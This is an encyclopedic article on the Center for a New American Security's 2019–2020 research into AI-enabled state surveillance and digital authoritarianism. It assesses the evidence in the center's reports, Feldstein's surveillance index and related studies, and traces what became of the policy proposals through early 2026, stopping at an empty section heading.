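# The Center for a New American Security on AI-enabled surveillance and digital authoritarianism

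## How CNAS came to study digital authoritarianism, 2019 to early 2020

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington national security and defence think tank that describes itself as independent and bipartisan. From about 2019 to 2021 it researched how authoritarian governments use digital technology to control people, how they export those methods, and how democracies should respond. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the views in its publications are those of the individual writers. Its main writer on surveillance was Kara Frederick, a fellow in the Technology and National Security Program. Frederick had spent six years as a counterterrorism analyst at the Department of Defense, then helped create and lead a counterterrorism analysis programme at Facebook. Her main report on surveillance, "The Razor's Edge", came out in September 2020, and "Democracy by Design" followed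 that December.

Digital authoritarianism is a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control people without effective legal limits. It includes AI-enabled surveillance, in which software such as face recognition or pattern detection does the sorting and matching that people once did. *The Autocrat's New Tool Kit* (Fontaine and Frederick, 2019) reports that by early 2019 Moscow had about 5,000 cameras with face-recognition software, and that the state could match a face of interest against passport databases, police files and VK, Russia's most popular social network. Unlike older camera systems, this kind does not need an officer to watch the screens or know the face beforehand. Feldstein (2019), a scholar of digital repression, argued more generally that AI ties together and strengthens tools that governments already have.

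Many observers had expected the internet to weaken dictatorships. Dictators depend on keeping information scarce and opponents scattered, and cheap publishing and messaging looked likely to end both. This hope peaked in the early 2010s, when social media helped protesters bring down long-ruling leaders in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen. CNAS's description of its *Digital Freedom Forum* begins with disappointment in a technology that people had seen as the great "democratizer" of the age.

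### The initiative and its funder

CNAS announced the programme on 25 February 2019 under the title *Countering High-Tech Illiberalism* (2019). "High-tech illiberalism" is its wider name for uses of technology that weaken rights and democracy, at home or abroad, and it takes in propaganda as well as surveillance. The plan was for two years of work across the whole center under Richard Fontaine, the chief executive, Ely Ratner, the executive vice president, and Paul Scharre, who directed the technology program. The money came from the Quadrivium Foundation of James and Kathryn Murdoch. CNAS's project page lists six lines of work:

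| Line of work | Lead | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Freedom Initiative | Paul Scharre | Protect digital democracy in the United States and abroad |
| Blunting China's New Authoritarian Toolkit | Daniel Kliman | A US and allied strategy on China's digital infrastructure |
| Impairing Illiberal Populism | Andrea Kendall-Taylor | How media and the digital space feed democratic decline |
| Combatting the Use of Financial Technology to Advance Political Illiberalism | Elizabeth Rosenberg | Illiberal states' use of new financial technology |
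| Assessing the Authoritarian Advantage | Andrea Kendall-Taylor | Where autocracies gain most from technology |
| Projecting Future Digital Threats to Democracy | Loren DeJonge Schulman | Scenarios of future threats |

Frederick's two reports of 2020 came out of the Digital Freedom Initiative. An advisory group, the Digital Freedom Forum, informed that work. CNAS (2019) launched the Forum on 20 November with three co-chairs: Jeh Johnson, a former secretary of homeland security; Kelly Ayotte, a former Republican senator; and Nicole Wong, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States. Scharre was its executive director and Frederick its research director. Its members included civil-liberties groups and James Murdoch, the co-founder of the foundation that paid for the project. A later list also included a vice president for public policy at Facebook, which had a stake in the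 recommendations. Murdoch's and Facebook's involvement doesn't discredit the findings.

### "The Autocrat's New Tool Kit"

Fontaine and Frederick published their essay in the Wall Street Journal on 15 March 2019, less than three weeks after the launch. About half of it concerns propaganda, including messages that software tailors to each reader, automated accounts that pass for people, and forged audio and video. The other half is about surveillance. Connected devices produce ever more records of what people do, and language software can analyse those records for mood and intent. A California start-up, Predictim, was already rating babysitters from their social-media posts, and a government could combine the same technique with other data to score a citizen's patriotism or likelihood of dissent. Specialised chips speed up the analysis, and a "smart city" joins cameras, payments and police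 files into one system. Fontaine and Frederick argued that although the internet dispersed data, the newer tools can concentrate its power in a few hands.

Much of this was forecast, and they acknowledged that the loyalty-scoring applications did not yet exist. Their present-day cases came largely from press reports. Venezuela had issued a smart-chip identity card that people needed for health care and subsidised food, and the Chinese company ZTE stored the data. In Zimbabwe, they wrote, the Chinese firm CloudWalk had sold the government a mass face-recognition system and would receive images of millions of Zimbabweans' faces in return, to improve its algorithms. Two months earlier, Feldstein (2019), in *Road to Digital Unfreedom*, had been more careful, writing that CloudWalk had "reportedly signed a deal" in April 2018 to supply the security services and build a national image database.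 A reported deal does not show that a system was working, so the case is better evidence that Chinese firms wanted to export such tools than that the tools had strengthened anyone's hold on power in Zimbabwe.

Fontaine and Frederick also noted that the US Department of Homeland Security and the San Diego police had used face recognition at large public events. Free and repressive governments can therefore use the same product, but for different purposes and under different laws. Axios' *A paradise for the age of the techno-autocrat* (2019), which covered the essay that week, quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci on the weakness of that distinction. She said it was ahistorical to think Western governments would not want such a tool too. Fontaine and Frederick wanted sanctions on those who use the technology for repression, higher costs for complicit companies, and investment in countermeasures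 like the encryption tools the State Department had sponsored. They also wanted free governments to distinguish ordinary policing from political control, but gave no test for doing so. Frederick took up that problem in her 2020 reports.

### "The Digital Dictators" and the Stasi comparison

In February 2020 Kendall-Taylor, who directed CNAS's Transatlantic Security Program, and the political scientists Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright published *The Digital Dictators: How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* in Foreign Affairs. The article uses the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, as its benchmark. By 1989 the Stasi had almost 100,000 regular employees and, by some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million. The article also gives a ratio of one spy for every 66 citizens, which implies about 240,000 spies, although even the lowest count of staff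 and informants together comes to 600,000. The mismatch matters little to the argument, because most dictatorships never came near either figure. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had one agent or informant for every 5,090 people and Chad under Hissène Habré had one for every 10,000, though North Korea, with one for every 40, is an exception.

The Stasi needed decades to recruit, train and keep the loyalty of all those people. A government today, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues argued, can buy the equipment and train a small group of officials, often with Chinese help. Software then monitors text messages, posts and movements, so the government doesn't have to pay people to do it. Once people assume they are being watched, they change what they say and do, and the regime need not use open force. In their account, China is the leading supplier but far from the only one. Israeli and Italian firms sold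 surveillance software to Uganda, and American firms exported face recognition to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The first two steps, automation and lower cost, are easy to accept. The third is a claim about psychology that the essay supports with no measurement, and its leading example doesn't fit it well. In Xinjiang, in western China, face-recognition gates sort Uighurs who may pass from those the police will detain on sight, but the government had also carried out physical repression on an enormous scale, putting more than a million people in camps. The essay argues that surveillance helps a regime identify whom to arrest, and so avoid the indiscriminate violence that provokes a backlash. This is plausible, but it is a different claim from the one about quiet self-restraint.

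### The study behind the essay

The full statistics came out a month later in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2020), which tested whether digital repression is associated with fewer protests, more violence and longer rule. The data on repression come from V-Dem's *Digital Society Project*, a survey in which hundreds of country experts rate governments' behaviour online for each year since 2000. Frantz and colleagues combined six of the ratings into one index: censorship, monitoring and shutdowns of social media; shutdowns and filtering of the internet; and state-controlled alternatives to the usual platforms. The six ratings move together closely, with a reliability score of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. A second index measures capacity, meaning what a government could do online, whether or not it does.

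Protest was the outcome that mattered most to them, because the way dictatorships fall had changed. Coups ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16 percent. Of those that collapsed between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9 percent and protests 23 percent.

The model compares each regime with itself. It relates protest in one year to digital repression in the year before and includes each regime's own average, so the estimate comes from years in which a government repressed more or less than usual. It also adjusts for digital capacity, population, the leader's years in office, time since the last protest, use of domestic online media, and the general upward trend. Without the one-year lag, a result of protest could be confused with its cause. For example, the experts lowered Tunisia's repression score for 2011 after protesters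 toppled its ruler that year.

A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowers the chance of any protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 percent. A second measure, based on the number of protests, falls by roughly 6 to 10 percent. The first effect weakens over the period and the second strengthens, so there is no clear sign that the tools were becoming more effective. Torture and political killing tended to rise in the same years as digital repression, and digital repression helped predict later violence, but not the reverse. This fits the idea that digital tools help direct force rather than replace it.

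The results on survival are much weaker. When regimes are compared with one another, a one-unit increase in digital repression goes with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against a baseline of 3.7 percent. That would be a large effect if it held, but it loses statistical significance under two other standard methods. When each regime is compared with itself over time, the estimate is close to zero. With only 41 collapses in the sample, a modest effect would be hard to detect either way. Frantz and colleagues said plainly that the finding was small and statistically insignificant, but in their Foreign Affairs essay they had told a general audience that digital autocracies "have grown far more durable". They based that claim on a raw comparison (37 of 91 regimes fell, and the survivors had higher digital repression) and on the typical dictatorship's time in power,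 which had risen from about ten years before 2000 to nearly 25 since. But many of the survivors were already old. The regimes in China and North Korea date from the 1940s and Saudi Arabia's from 1927. Regimes that old have had plenty of time to build censorship systems, so durability may lead to digital repression as easily as the reverse.

The protest result deserves more confidence, with limits. Comparing a regime with itself over time controls for whatever is constant about the country, but not for other things that change at the same time. In Cambodia, the study's own example, the government blocked Facebook for a time, closed internet cafés and set up a "Cyber War Team" after the disputed 2013 election, and protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also put down protests with brute force, and the counts can't show which of these measures caused the decline. On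 the other hand, if governments tighten controls when they expect trouble, the estimate will understate the true effect.

Expert ratings are also uncertain, but V-Dem uses them because nobody can observe many of these practices directly. *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis* (2023) found that experts were better than technical measurement at identifying censorship in very repressive states, where verifiable information is scarce.

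None of the six ratings measures AI, which matters more for the CNAS argument than any of the statistical points. A government can cut off the internet without AI. The study ranks South Sudan and Turkmenistan above China in average digital repression, an order that is more plausible as a measure of blocking and shutdowns than of AI-enabled surveillance. The study is therefore evidence about digital authoritarianism in general. In early 2020, the claim that software could now do the Stasi's work rested on examples and reasoning, and tests of AI itself came later.

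### Systemic risk: Frederick's Senate testimony

Between the two essays, on 5 November 2019, Frederick made a related argument about Americans' data to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, testifying on how companies leave it open to "criminals, China, and other bad actors". Frederick (2019) argued in *How Corporations and Big Tech Leave Our Data Exposed to Criminals* that Americans face "systemic risk" from platforms that operate in, or belong to companies in, countries with no rule of law and a record of cyber espionage and forced technology transfer. The danger comes from the country's political and legal system, whatever a particular company there intends.

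TikTok was the main example. Its parent, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and Article Seven of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. ByteDance told the senators that it kept American users' data in the United States and Singapore and that no government directed its moderation. In her written answers, *Questions for the Record* (2019), Frederick replied that storage in the United States could "mitigate, but not prevent" access, since Beijing has leverage over the people who can reach the data. She contrasted ByteDance's position with that of Apple, which in 2016 refused to follow an FBI demand and a court order after the San Bernardino attack. Apple could appeal, but ByteDance would have no independent court to hear it and no free press to take up its case.

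Frederick therefore argued that "country-agnostic" rules, which treat vendors alike wherever they come from, do not address the problem. She asked Congress to require reviews of imported information technology against criteria such as an independent judiciary, a free press and some recourse against government demands for data. She also wanted American firms to adopt rules for dealing with authoritarian governments, and Congress to explore a national data-protection framework.

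The argument shows convincingly that Americans' TikTok data was exposed to Beijing, but not that Beijing had obtained it. The closest evidence in the testimony is TikTok's privacy policy, which until February 2019 allowed the company to share data with affiliates in China but doesn't show that it did. Frederick conceded that China applied its laws unevenly and that ByteDance itself might not know how they would work. Whether exposure alone justifies excluding a company depends on how much precaution is warranted. Some of her other criteria are also loose. For example, her list of warning signs includes government subsidies for private industry, which are fairly common in democracies.

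Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, linked concerns about Apple's operations in China and TikTok's in the United States, calling them "two sides of the same coin" (Brody and Stoller, 2019, *Apple, TikTok faulted by US Republican senator over China ties*). Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Yale Law School and the think tank New America, rejected that link before the same subcommittee on 4 March 2020, at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Dangerous Partners* hearing (2020). Sacks said that Apple in China mainly handles the data of Chinese citizens, while TikTok in the United States mainly handles that of Americans, and that these separate risks need separate policies.

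The objection also applies to Frederick's definition, since "operating in or owned by" covers both cases. It is weaker against her recommendations, which treat the cases separately, with import reviews for foreign vendors and rules of conduct for American firms abroad. Each measure addresses only one case, since an import review of TikTok would not protect an iPhone owner in China and a code of conduct for Apple in Beijing would not limit what ByteDance collects in Ohio.

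## The argument of "The Razor's Edge", September 2020

Frederick's Senate testimony had dealt mainly with what one company could be made to hand over. In CNAS's *The Razor's Edge* (2020), she covered surveillance as a whole: how the technology works, how China uses and sells it, and what separates a democracy from a dictatorship when both have the same tools. Most of her argument rests on that last distinction. She wrote that democracies, unlike repressive governments, settle the limits of surveillance through courts, the press, civil society and public debate.

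### From a street camera to a police alert

Frederick treats surveillance as an ecosystem of interdependent parts. Sensors collect data, networks carry it, and processing extracts information a government can use.

A street camera records a woman walking past, and a network carries the video to a computer. In China's Skynet camera programme, gateways deliver footage from main roads and checkpoints to police command centres, according to *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* (Peterson, 2020). Software on the computer finds her face and converts its features into numbers, which it compares with the numbers for stored photographs. It can compare her picture with one photograph, to confirm that she is who she says she is, or with a whole library, to find her name. If the resemblance passes a set threshold and her name is on a watch list, the system alerts an officer,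 who decides whether to stop her.

Improvement in any part makes the others more useful. Faster mobile networks let a city connect more cameras. "Edge computing", in which the camera or a machine near it does some of the analysis, reduces the data the network has to carry. Better software extracts more information from each picture, which makes it worth buying more cameras. Matching software also saves staff, because a police force needs people only to handle the alerts. Without it, a force that doubles its cameras needs roughly twice as many people to watch the screens. With matching software, most of the cost of covering another street is equipment, which keeps getting cheaper. Frederick therefore expected that surveillance would soon be cheap, easy and everywhere.

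How much labour this saves depends on accuracy. If a system compares 100,000 passers-by a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, officers have 100 innocent people to check, even if nobody on the watch list went by. Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) cites US government tests in which the failure rate for searching a photo database fell from 4.0 percent in 2014 to 0.2 percent in 2018. It also cites an independent review that put the error rate of the London police's system at 81 percent. Both figures can be right because the first is the share of searches that miss a photograph in the database, and the second is the share of alerts that pick out the wrong person. Computing power was another limit. Peterson notes that a vice president of Megvii, a leading Chinese face-recognition company, said its technology would need a supercomputer to scan more than 1,000 faces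 at a time.

The ecosystem Frederick describes also includes the companies, markets and laws around the equipment. Hikvision, the Chinese company that sells more surveillance cameras than any other, relied on chips designed in the United States. A government that controls the supply of such a component can therefore affect surveillance in places where its laws don't apply, and some of her recommendations depend on that.

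### China: ambitions and gaps

In Frederick's account, the Chinese authorities want to combine the data that separate agencies and companies hold on each person. Her example is a police collection of voice samples, which Human Rights Watch found was linked to identity numbers and, through them, to ethnicity, home address and hotel stays. The Police Cloud programme, which the Ministry of Public Security launched in 2015, extends this approach. According to Peterson, it includes camera footage, medical histories, supermarket memberships, delivery records and petitions to the government. The police use it to trace people's movements and relationships, and especially to track "focus personnel", a category that includes petitioners as well as terrorism suspects.

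The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang goes furthest. It draws on face-recognition cameras, devices that pick up wireless signals, and scans of number plates and identity cards at checkpoints. The authorities add health, banking and legal records, and, Feldstein writes, DNA samples that all residents aged 12 to 65 must give. Software searches this data for behaviour the police consider suspicious, such as using WhatsApp, driving someone else's car or consuming "too much" electricity. It then alerts officers, who question the person and may send them to a camp. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's mobile app to learn how the platform worked, so this part of Frederick's case is better supported than most.

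Xinjiang is a poor example of surveillance that needs fewer people. Peterson describes closely spaced police stations and officials who stay in residents' homes, both used alongside the software. Peterson also qualifies the common description of Xinjiang as China's test lab, which Frederick shares, noting that neither Skynet nor Sharp Eyes, the rural camera programme, began there.

Frederick's third theme is the link between what people do online and what happens to them in person. Uighurs who receive a call from a foreign number may face immediate arrest, according to Wired. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that police had arrested users of the messaging service WeChat for insulting officers. She bases the wider claim that police were responding in real time on posts by Paul Mozur, a New York Times reporter in China, who described a link between all online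 and offline behaviour as the eventual goal. These sources show that people got police visits for what they wrote, but not how often this happened or how much of the detection was automatic.

She reports that China's Supreme People's Court had blacklisted 8.8 million people by late 2017 and treats this as part of a system for scoring conduct. This figure also needs care, because the court's list is mostly of people who had not complied with judgments, for instance by leaving debts unpaid. Blacklisting can still be harsh, but it is very different from using software to judge loyalty.

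Frederick acknowledged gaps in the system. Cities had bought incompatible systems from different companies. Telephone companies did not share location data with local police, who built their own trackers and ended up with duplicate databases that could contradict each other. She wrote that most cameras had no face recognition, although Peterson found no reliable count of those that did. Better-off people were easier to follow because they used high-speed trains and the internet more, but Mozur reported in *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* that police often use the system to target migrant workers and ethnic minorities.

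Frederick argued that these gaps need not weaken the system as a deterrent, because people can't tell which cameras recognise faces or which databases connect, so they have to behave as if all of them do. This is reasonable, but if uncertainty is enough, a government could get much of the effect from dummy cameras and a few well-publicised arrests, and the quality of the AI would hardly matter. Under this argument, both a working system and a broken one also count as evidence of control. Like Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, Frederick gives no measurements of how people's behaviour changes.

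### Exporting equipment and rules

Frederick describes two kinds of export, the first of which is equipment. From 2011, two Chinese companies, Huawei and the state-run electronics trader CEIEC, built most of ECU-911, Ecuador's national surveillance system. Malaysian police used cameras with face recognition from the Chinese start-up Yitu, and Belgrade planned to install 1,000 Huawei cameras in 800 places. She argues that government support lets Chinese firms undercut competitors, and that the firms gain access to local data once established.

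Her list includes both finished systems and prospective ones. The start-up SenseTime had "explored a bid" in Singapore, and had reportedly opened an office and met officials in the United Arab Emirates. She repeats the Zimbabwean case as a completed sale that gave CloudWalk access to part of the country's biometric data, but in December 2019 the Los Angeles Times (2019) described Zimbabwe's airports as still testing face recognition. She gives less support for her claim about data than for her claim about sales, saying only of Zimbabwe and of Venezuela's identity cards that a Chinese company obtained the information.

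The second export is rules, meaning laws and technical standards. Her main legal example is a Vietnamese cybersecurity law of June 2018, which she calls "akin to China's". It required service providers to give user data to the authorities without a court order, store data in Vietnam and open offices there on request. She describes it as a draft that officials tried to introduce, but the National Assembly passed it that month and it took effect in January 2019, so she understated her case. Her case for the law's Chinese origin is weaker. Vietnam is a one-party state with its own reasons to want such powers, and a resemblance between two laws doesn't show that one government took the text or the idea from the other. She also cites Russia's requirement that companies install interception equipment for the security services, which is not a Chinese model.

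### What the figure of 60 countries means

Frederick's best-known statistic is that China exports AI surveillance technology to more than 60 countries, 36 of them in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The statistic comes from the index Feldstein published at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September 2019.

Feldstein checked 176 countries for three technologies: "smart city" platforms with a link to public security, face recognition, and "smart policing", which includes software that predicts crime. One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents and other public sources, mostly from 2017 to 2019. They found good evidence of at least one of the three in at least 75 countries, and technology linked to Chinese companies in 63 of those. The 63 include China and Hong Kong, which the index lists separately,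 so the number of foreign buyers is 61, still "more than 60".

American companies supplied 32 countries, with IBM in eleven, Palantir in nine and Cisco in six. Ecuador, one of Frederick's Chinese cases, had Cisco among its suppliers too. Feldstein found that repressive governments rarely bought from a single source, and that China sold to liberal democracies as much as to authoritarian states. Liberal democracies were in fact the likeliest users:

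| Type of government | Share using AI surveillance |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 51 percent |
| Electoral or illiberal democracy | 41 percent |
| Electoral or competitive autocracy | 41 percent |
| Closed autocracy | 37 percent |

Wealth probably explains a good part of this. Feldstein found that military spending predicted adoption better than type of government did. His index included 40 of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets, and such countries tend to have money and technical skill.

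The index does not measure how much a government uses a system, so one pilot project counts the same as a national network. Feldstein also did not try to separate lawful from unlawful uses, because governments hide too much of what they do. Even the reported presence of a system can be misleading. A Thai technology expert told him that the "smart city" in Phuket had turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists. Evidence of abuse has to come from elsewhere, such as the Wall Street Journal investigation he cites, which found that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents.

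The index is also a poor guide to how fast AI surveillance is spreading. In 2018, Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' liberties, found Chinese AI surveillance in 18 of 65 countries, a count also included in Frederick's report. A year later, Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65 and called this a rise. But his sources covered several years and he could rarely tell when a system was introduced, so some of the difference must come from a more thorough search.

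### The claim about UN standards

Frederick also wrote that China had submitted every surveillance standard proposed to the United Nations in the past three years, citing a Financial Times article of December 2019. The claim concerns the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021), a study of China's role in setting standards, counts 33 items with "surveillance" in the title on the ITU's agenda for 2017 to 2020. Editors from Chinese companies, universities and other bodies led them. Frederick's claim is therefore close to right, but it applies to only one UN agency, and the proposals came from many organisations rather than from the Chinese state.

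Proposing a standard is also easier than getting it adopted. By November 2021 the ITU had approved 15 of the 33, dropped two and was still studying 16. The most controversial, China Telecom's 2019 proposal for face recognition in video surveillance, was one of the two dropped. It covered uses from searching for suspects to tracking the path of frequent visitors through a shopping mall. European critics objected that it could enable discrimination by race or sex, and that a technical committee should not settle policy questions. Several governments had the proposal moved to a stricter approval procedure in June 2020, and the ITU dropped it in April 2021, seven months after Frederick's report.

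The rejection had limited effect, because a standard that the ITU had approved in 2019 already describes searching large amounts of video for a person by face, clothing or build. Developing countries often adopt the agency's standards as policy, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. The main international standards bodies outside the UN have also adopted more than 100 standards on biometrics, and *Geopolitics of digital standards* notes that some of these probably raise the same problems.

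### Swing states

Frederick placed the "swing states" between China and the democracies. These are countries such as India, Brazil, Turkey, the Philippines and Indonesia that mix democratic and illiberal government. She expected their choices to decide how the world uses surveillance, because they have large populations and technical ability, and because India and Brazil were about to become the biggest markets for security cameras.

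Brazil is the paper's best evidence that such countries learn from China. Several Brazilian officials visited China in 2019 to see its surveillance methods, and in August a lawmaker introduced a bill to require face-recognition cameras in all public spaces. President Jair Bolsonaro signed two decrees that year to create a central database of citizens' biometric and other personal data. In the Philippines, lawmakers dropped their opposition to a $400 million contract for 12,000 Huawei cameras in Manila.

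For India, Frederick lists a proposed national face-recognition system, internet shutdowns and a biometric identity database of 1.3 billion people. These are good reasons to worry about privacy but weak evidence that India was imitating anyone. Feldstein names IBM, Microsoft and the Japanese company NEC among India's suppliers, along with Hikvision. Frederick also found that these governments were sensitive to public complaints about privacy, so her proposals concentrate on those governments.

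### Do democracies decide differently?

Frederick does not claim that democracies watch people less. By her figures, the United States has almost as much "surveillance coverage" as China, with one camera for every 4.6 people compared with one for every 4.1 in China. One might expect a bigger gap if public debate restrained surveillance.

The figures come from the market research company IHS Markit, and its press release, carried as TelecomTV's *The US has a security camera penetration rate rivalling China's*, gives more detail:

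| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in 2015 | 210 million | 47 million |
| Cameras in 2018 | 349 million | 70 million |
| People per camera in 2018 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Largest group of users | City surveillance | Shops and other businesses |

(Elsewhere Frederick gives China about 200 million cameras for 1.34 billion people, or one for nearly seven people, which is inconsistent with the 4.1.) The last row matters most. City surveillance was proportionally 4.5 times larger in China, while businesses do most of the watching in the United States, according to CBS News' *Video surveillance in U.S. described as on par with China*. "Coverage" is therefore the wrong word for what the ratio measures, because it counts a hotel's camera and a police camera equally, though the police generally need a legal order or the owner's consent to use the hotel's footage. Consent can be easy to get.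 CBS News notes that American police forces had joined Amazon in promoting its Ring doorbell cameras to householders.

So the camera count neither refutes nor supports Frederick's distinction, and her examples of the process at work are a better test. By early 2020, San Francisco, Oakland and three cities and towns in Massachusetts had banned their own officials from using face recognition, and ten state legislatures had bills to limit or study it. After a challenge from the American Civil Liberties Union in 2016, Facebook and Twitter cut off Geofeedia, a company that monitored social media. These are real constraints, and nobody in China could have imposed similar ones on the police.

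Other cases show that democratic process can stop surveillance, but can also come late or give surveillance a legal basis. "The Razor's Edge" offers the London police's trial of facial recognition as an example of a safeguard, but the police began regular use in January 2020, after the review that found the 81 percent error rate. The paper also describes a new plan to watch about 90 percent of Baltimore from aircraft. Police there had already done aerial surveillance in secret, and the public debated it only after the press found out. A federal appeals court ruled against the later programme in June 2021, after the city had ended it. In April 2020, Israel's Supreme Court stopped the security service from tracking COVID-19 patients' phones until parliament passed a law to allow it, which it did that July.

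People also argue publicly about surveillance outside democracies. A professor in Hangzhou sued a zoo that required visitors to scan their faces, and McGregor (2020) reported that the city was considering a ban on compulsory face recognition. In a Chinese survey of 6,000 people, 74 percent preferred other ways of proving their identity. The Los Angeles Times observed that critics there often worried more about data leaking to outsiders than about abuse by those who run the systems. According to Peterson, the Ministry of Public Security is accountable for its surveillance only to the Communist Party's top leaders.

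This suggests a narrower version of Frederick's distinction, that in a democracy someone outside the government can make the government itself stop. Feldstein uses international human rights law to test whether it should stop. Surveillance must be based on a clear and public law, be necessary and proportionate, and serve a legitimate interest of the whole country, not just of those in power. A democracy can debate a system at length and still fail all of these requirements, and Feldstein says even democracies with strong courts often do.

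### The pandemic forecast

Frederick finished her report during the first months of COVID-19 and expected the emergency to speed up the trends she had described. She predicted that China would use it to expand its surveillance and make the new measures permanent. Her main example was the Alipay Health Code, an app that gave each user a green, yellow or red code that determined whether they could move about freely. Its makers did not explain how it chose the colour, and the New York Times had reported that they developed it with the police. In May 2020 Hangzhou's health commission proposed to keep the system and add scores for habits such as smoking and drinking. Peterson made the same forecast a month after Frederick, arguing that China had no comprehensive privacy law and that officials were not discussing when to stop using the tools. However, a government notice of February 2020 forbade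 other uses of data collected to control the epidemic.

Officials did abuse the health codes. In June 2022, authorities in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red to keep them from protesting over frozen deposits, and the city later punished five officials. But the system did not become permanent. In December 2022, after protests against lockdowns, the national government dropped health-code checks in most public places, and the state telephone companies closed a companion app that recorded where people had travelled. Some of the software stayed in use for other purposes. Shanghai, for example, kept its code as a pass for transport and city services.

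India's app, Aarogya Setu, used Bluetooth and location data to estimate a person's risk of infection. The government called it voluntary but required its own employees to install it, and some cities threatened fines or jail for people without it. At least 45 organisations objected, and in late May 2020 the government said it would publish the source code. Frederick saw both an authoritarian habit and "democracy at work" in this episode. In February 2023 the government told parliament that it had ended the app's contact tracing and deleted the data, though the app continued as a health-records service.

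The forecast was therefore wrong about the best-known tools in both countries, though it may have been more accurate about less visible ones. Peterson reported that SenseTime and another Chinese company, Hanwang, had upgraded their software to identify people in masks, and the end of the health codes gave the police no reason to abandon that capability.

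## The proposals of 2020 and what became of them

Frederick ended "The Razor's Edge", CNAS's September report, with four recommendations for the United States. They were mostly outlines. Three months later, in *Democracy by Design*, Frederick (2020) tied several of them to a specific agency, document or legal tool.

| Proposal of September 2020 | Main changes in December 2020 |
|---|---|
| Democracies agree on principles for state surveillance and draw in the swing states | They also cooperate on digital trade, police requests for data and technical standards |
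| Congress passes a national data-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law, which overrides state laws |
| The State Department publishes a scorecard of abuse risk, alongside export controls | The indicators go into existing country reports, human-rights checks become binding, export controls cover end uses, and the National Security Council runs one process |
| The government funds privacy-preserving technology for export | The money goes through civilian agencies and a restored Open Technology Fund |

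Governments later took several steps that resemble these proposals. The resemblance does not show that CNAS caused them, and some of the work had begun before Frederick wrote.

### Shared principles

Under Frederick's plan for common principles, the State Department would first gather a group of established democracies to write them. Her model was Britain's "D10", a proposed club of the G7 countries with Australia, India and South Korea. The United States would then take the text to the Open Government Partnership, a voluntary body for transparent government that eight countries had founded in 2011. Brazil, Indonesia and the Philippines were founders along with the United States, so Washington could use the partnership to discuss surveillance with three swing states.

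In December she also proposed agreements under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets a partner country's police ask American companies directly for data. She wanted these only with governments that respect rights and due process. The United States had already signed one with Britain in 2019 and signed another with Australia in December 2021.

Joe Biden had promised a summit of democracies as a candidate in 2019, so his December 2021 Summit for Democracy was not Frederick's idea. Around the summit's second meeting, in March 2023, the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 36 governments, published its *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023), the closest thing to the principles she wanted. They cover internet controls that suppress rights, the use of big data to target dissidents or minorities, and video surveillance that uses AI to identify and follow people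 "without an appropriate legal basis". Under the principles, governments should limit how much data they collect and how long they keep it, test systems for bias, and give people a remedy for misuse.

The text is voluntary and leaves governments a lot of room. It treats necessity and proportionality, which Feldstein's legal test requires, as optional standards that lawful practice "may incorporate", although it also refers to international human rights obligations. Eight more governments joined the 36, according to *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies*, a notice from ICNL, a nonprofit that works on civil-society law. One was Ecuador, a buyer of Chinese surveillance equipment. But none of the five swing states that Frederick most wanted to reach took part.

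The United States led some of this work before leaving the Freedom Online Coalition. In October 2023 its ambassador read the coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 54th Session* (2023) to the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of 59 countries. The statement warned about the risks of surveillance technology. On 7 January 2026 a White House memorandum listed the coalition among the organisations to leave, and the coalition received formal notice on 10 February (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026).

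The U.S. General Services Administration (2026) had withdrawn the country from the Open Government Partnership on 15 January, with immediate effect. Its administrator, Edward Forst, objected to outside bodies judging an elected government, to the partnership's "divisive ideological agendas" and to the $5.6 million American taxpayers had contributed. He also wrote that many member governments showed little commitment to democratic principles. Frederick had wanted to use the partnership partly because it included governments at risk of going wrong. Both organisations continue, but the United States can no longer use its membership of either as she proposed.

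### A national privacy law

Frederick wanted the United States to set an example at home. She proposed a law that would strictly limit how long federal agencies keep data and require the government to tell the public how it uses personal information. It would also treat biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints, as sensitive, and restrict the linking of biometric databases to other systems. She aimed that restriction at the kind of combined police records she had described in China. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber policy, had already called for a law in March 2020, and Frederick asked Congress to adopt that recommendation.

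Congress came closest to passing a general privacy law in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill shared several features with Frederick's December outline, including extra protection for biometric data, enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission and priority over most state laws. The priority over state laws helped to defeat the bill. California's leaders objected that it would weaken the state's protections, Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker, took up their concern, and the full House never voted. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in June 2024 when the committee cancelled its session on the bill. At the start of 2026, the United States still had no general federal privacy law.

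Even if it had passed, the 2022 bill would have met only part of Frederick's request, because it exempted government agencies. It would have limited how a shop could use a customer's face scan, but not how the FBI could.

### The scorecard and export controls

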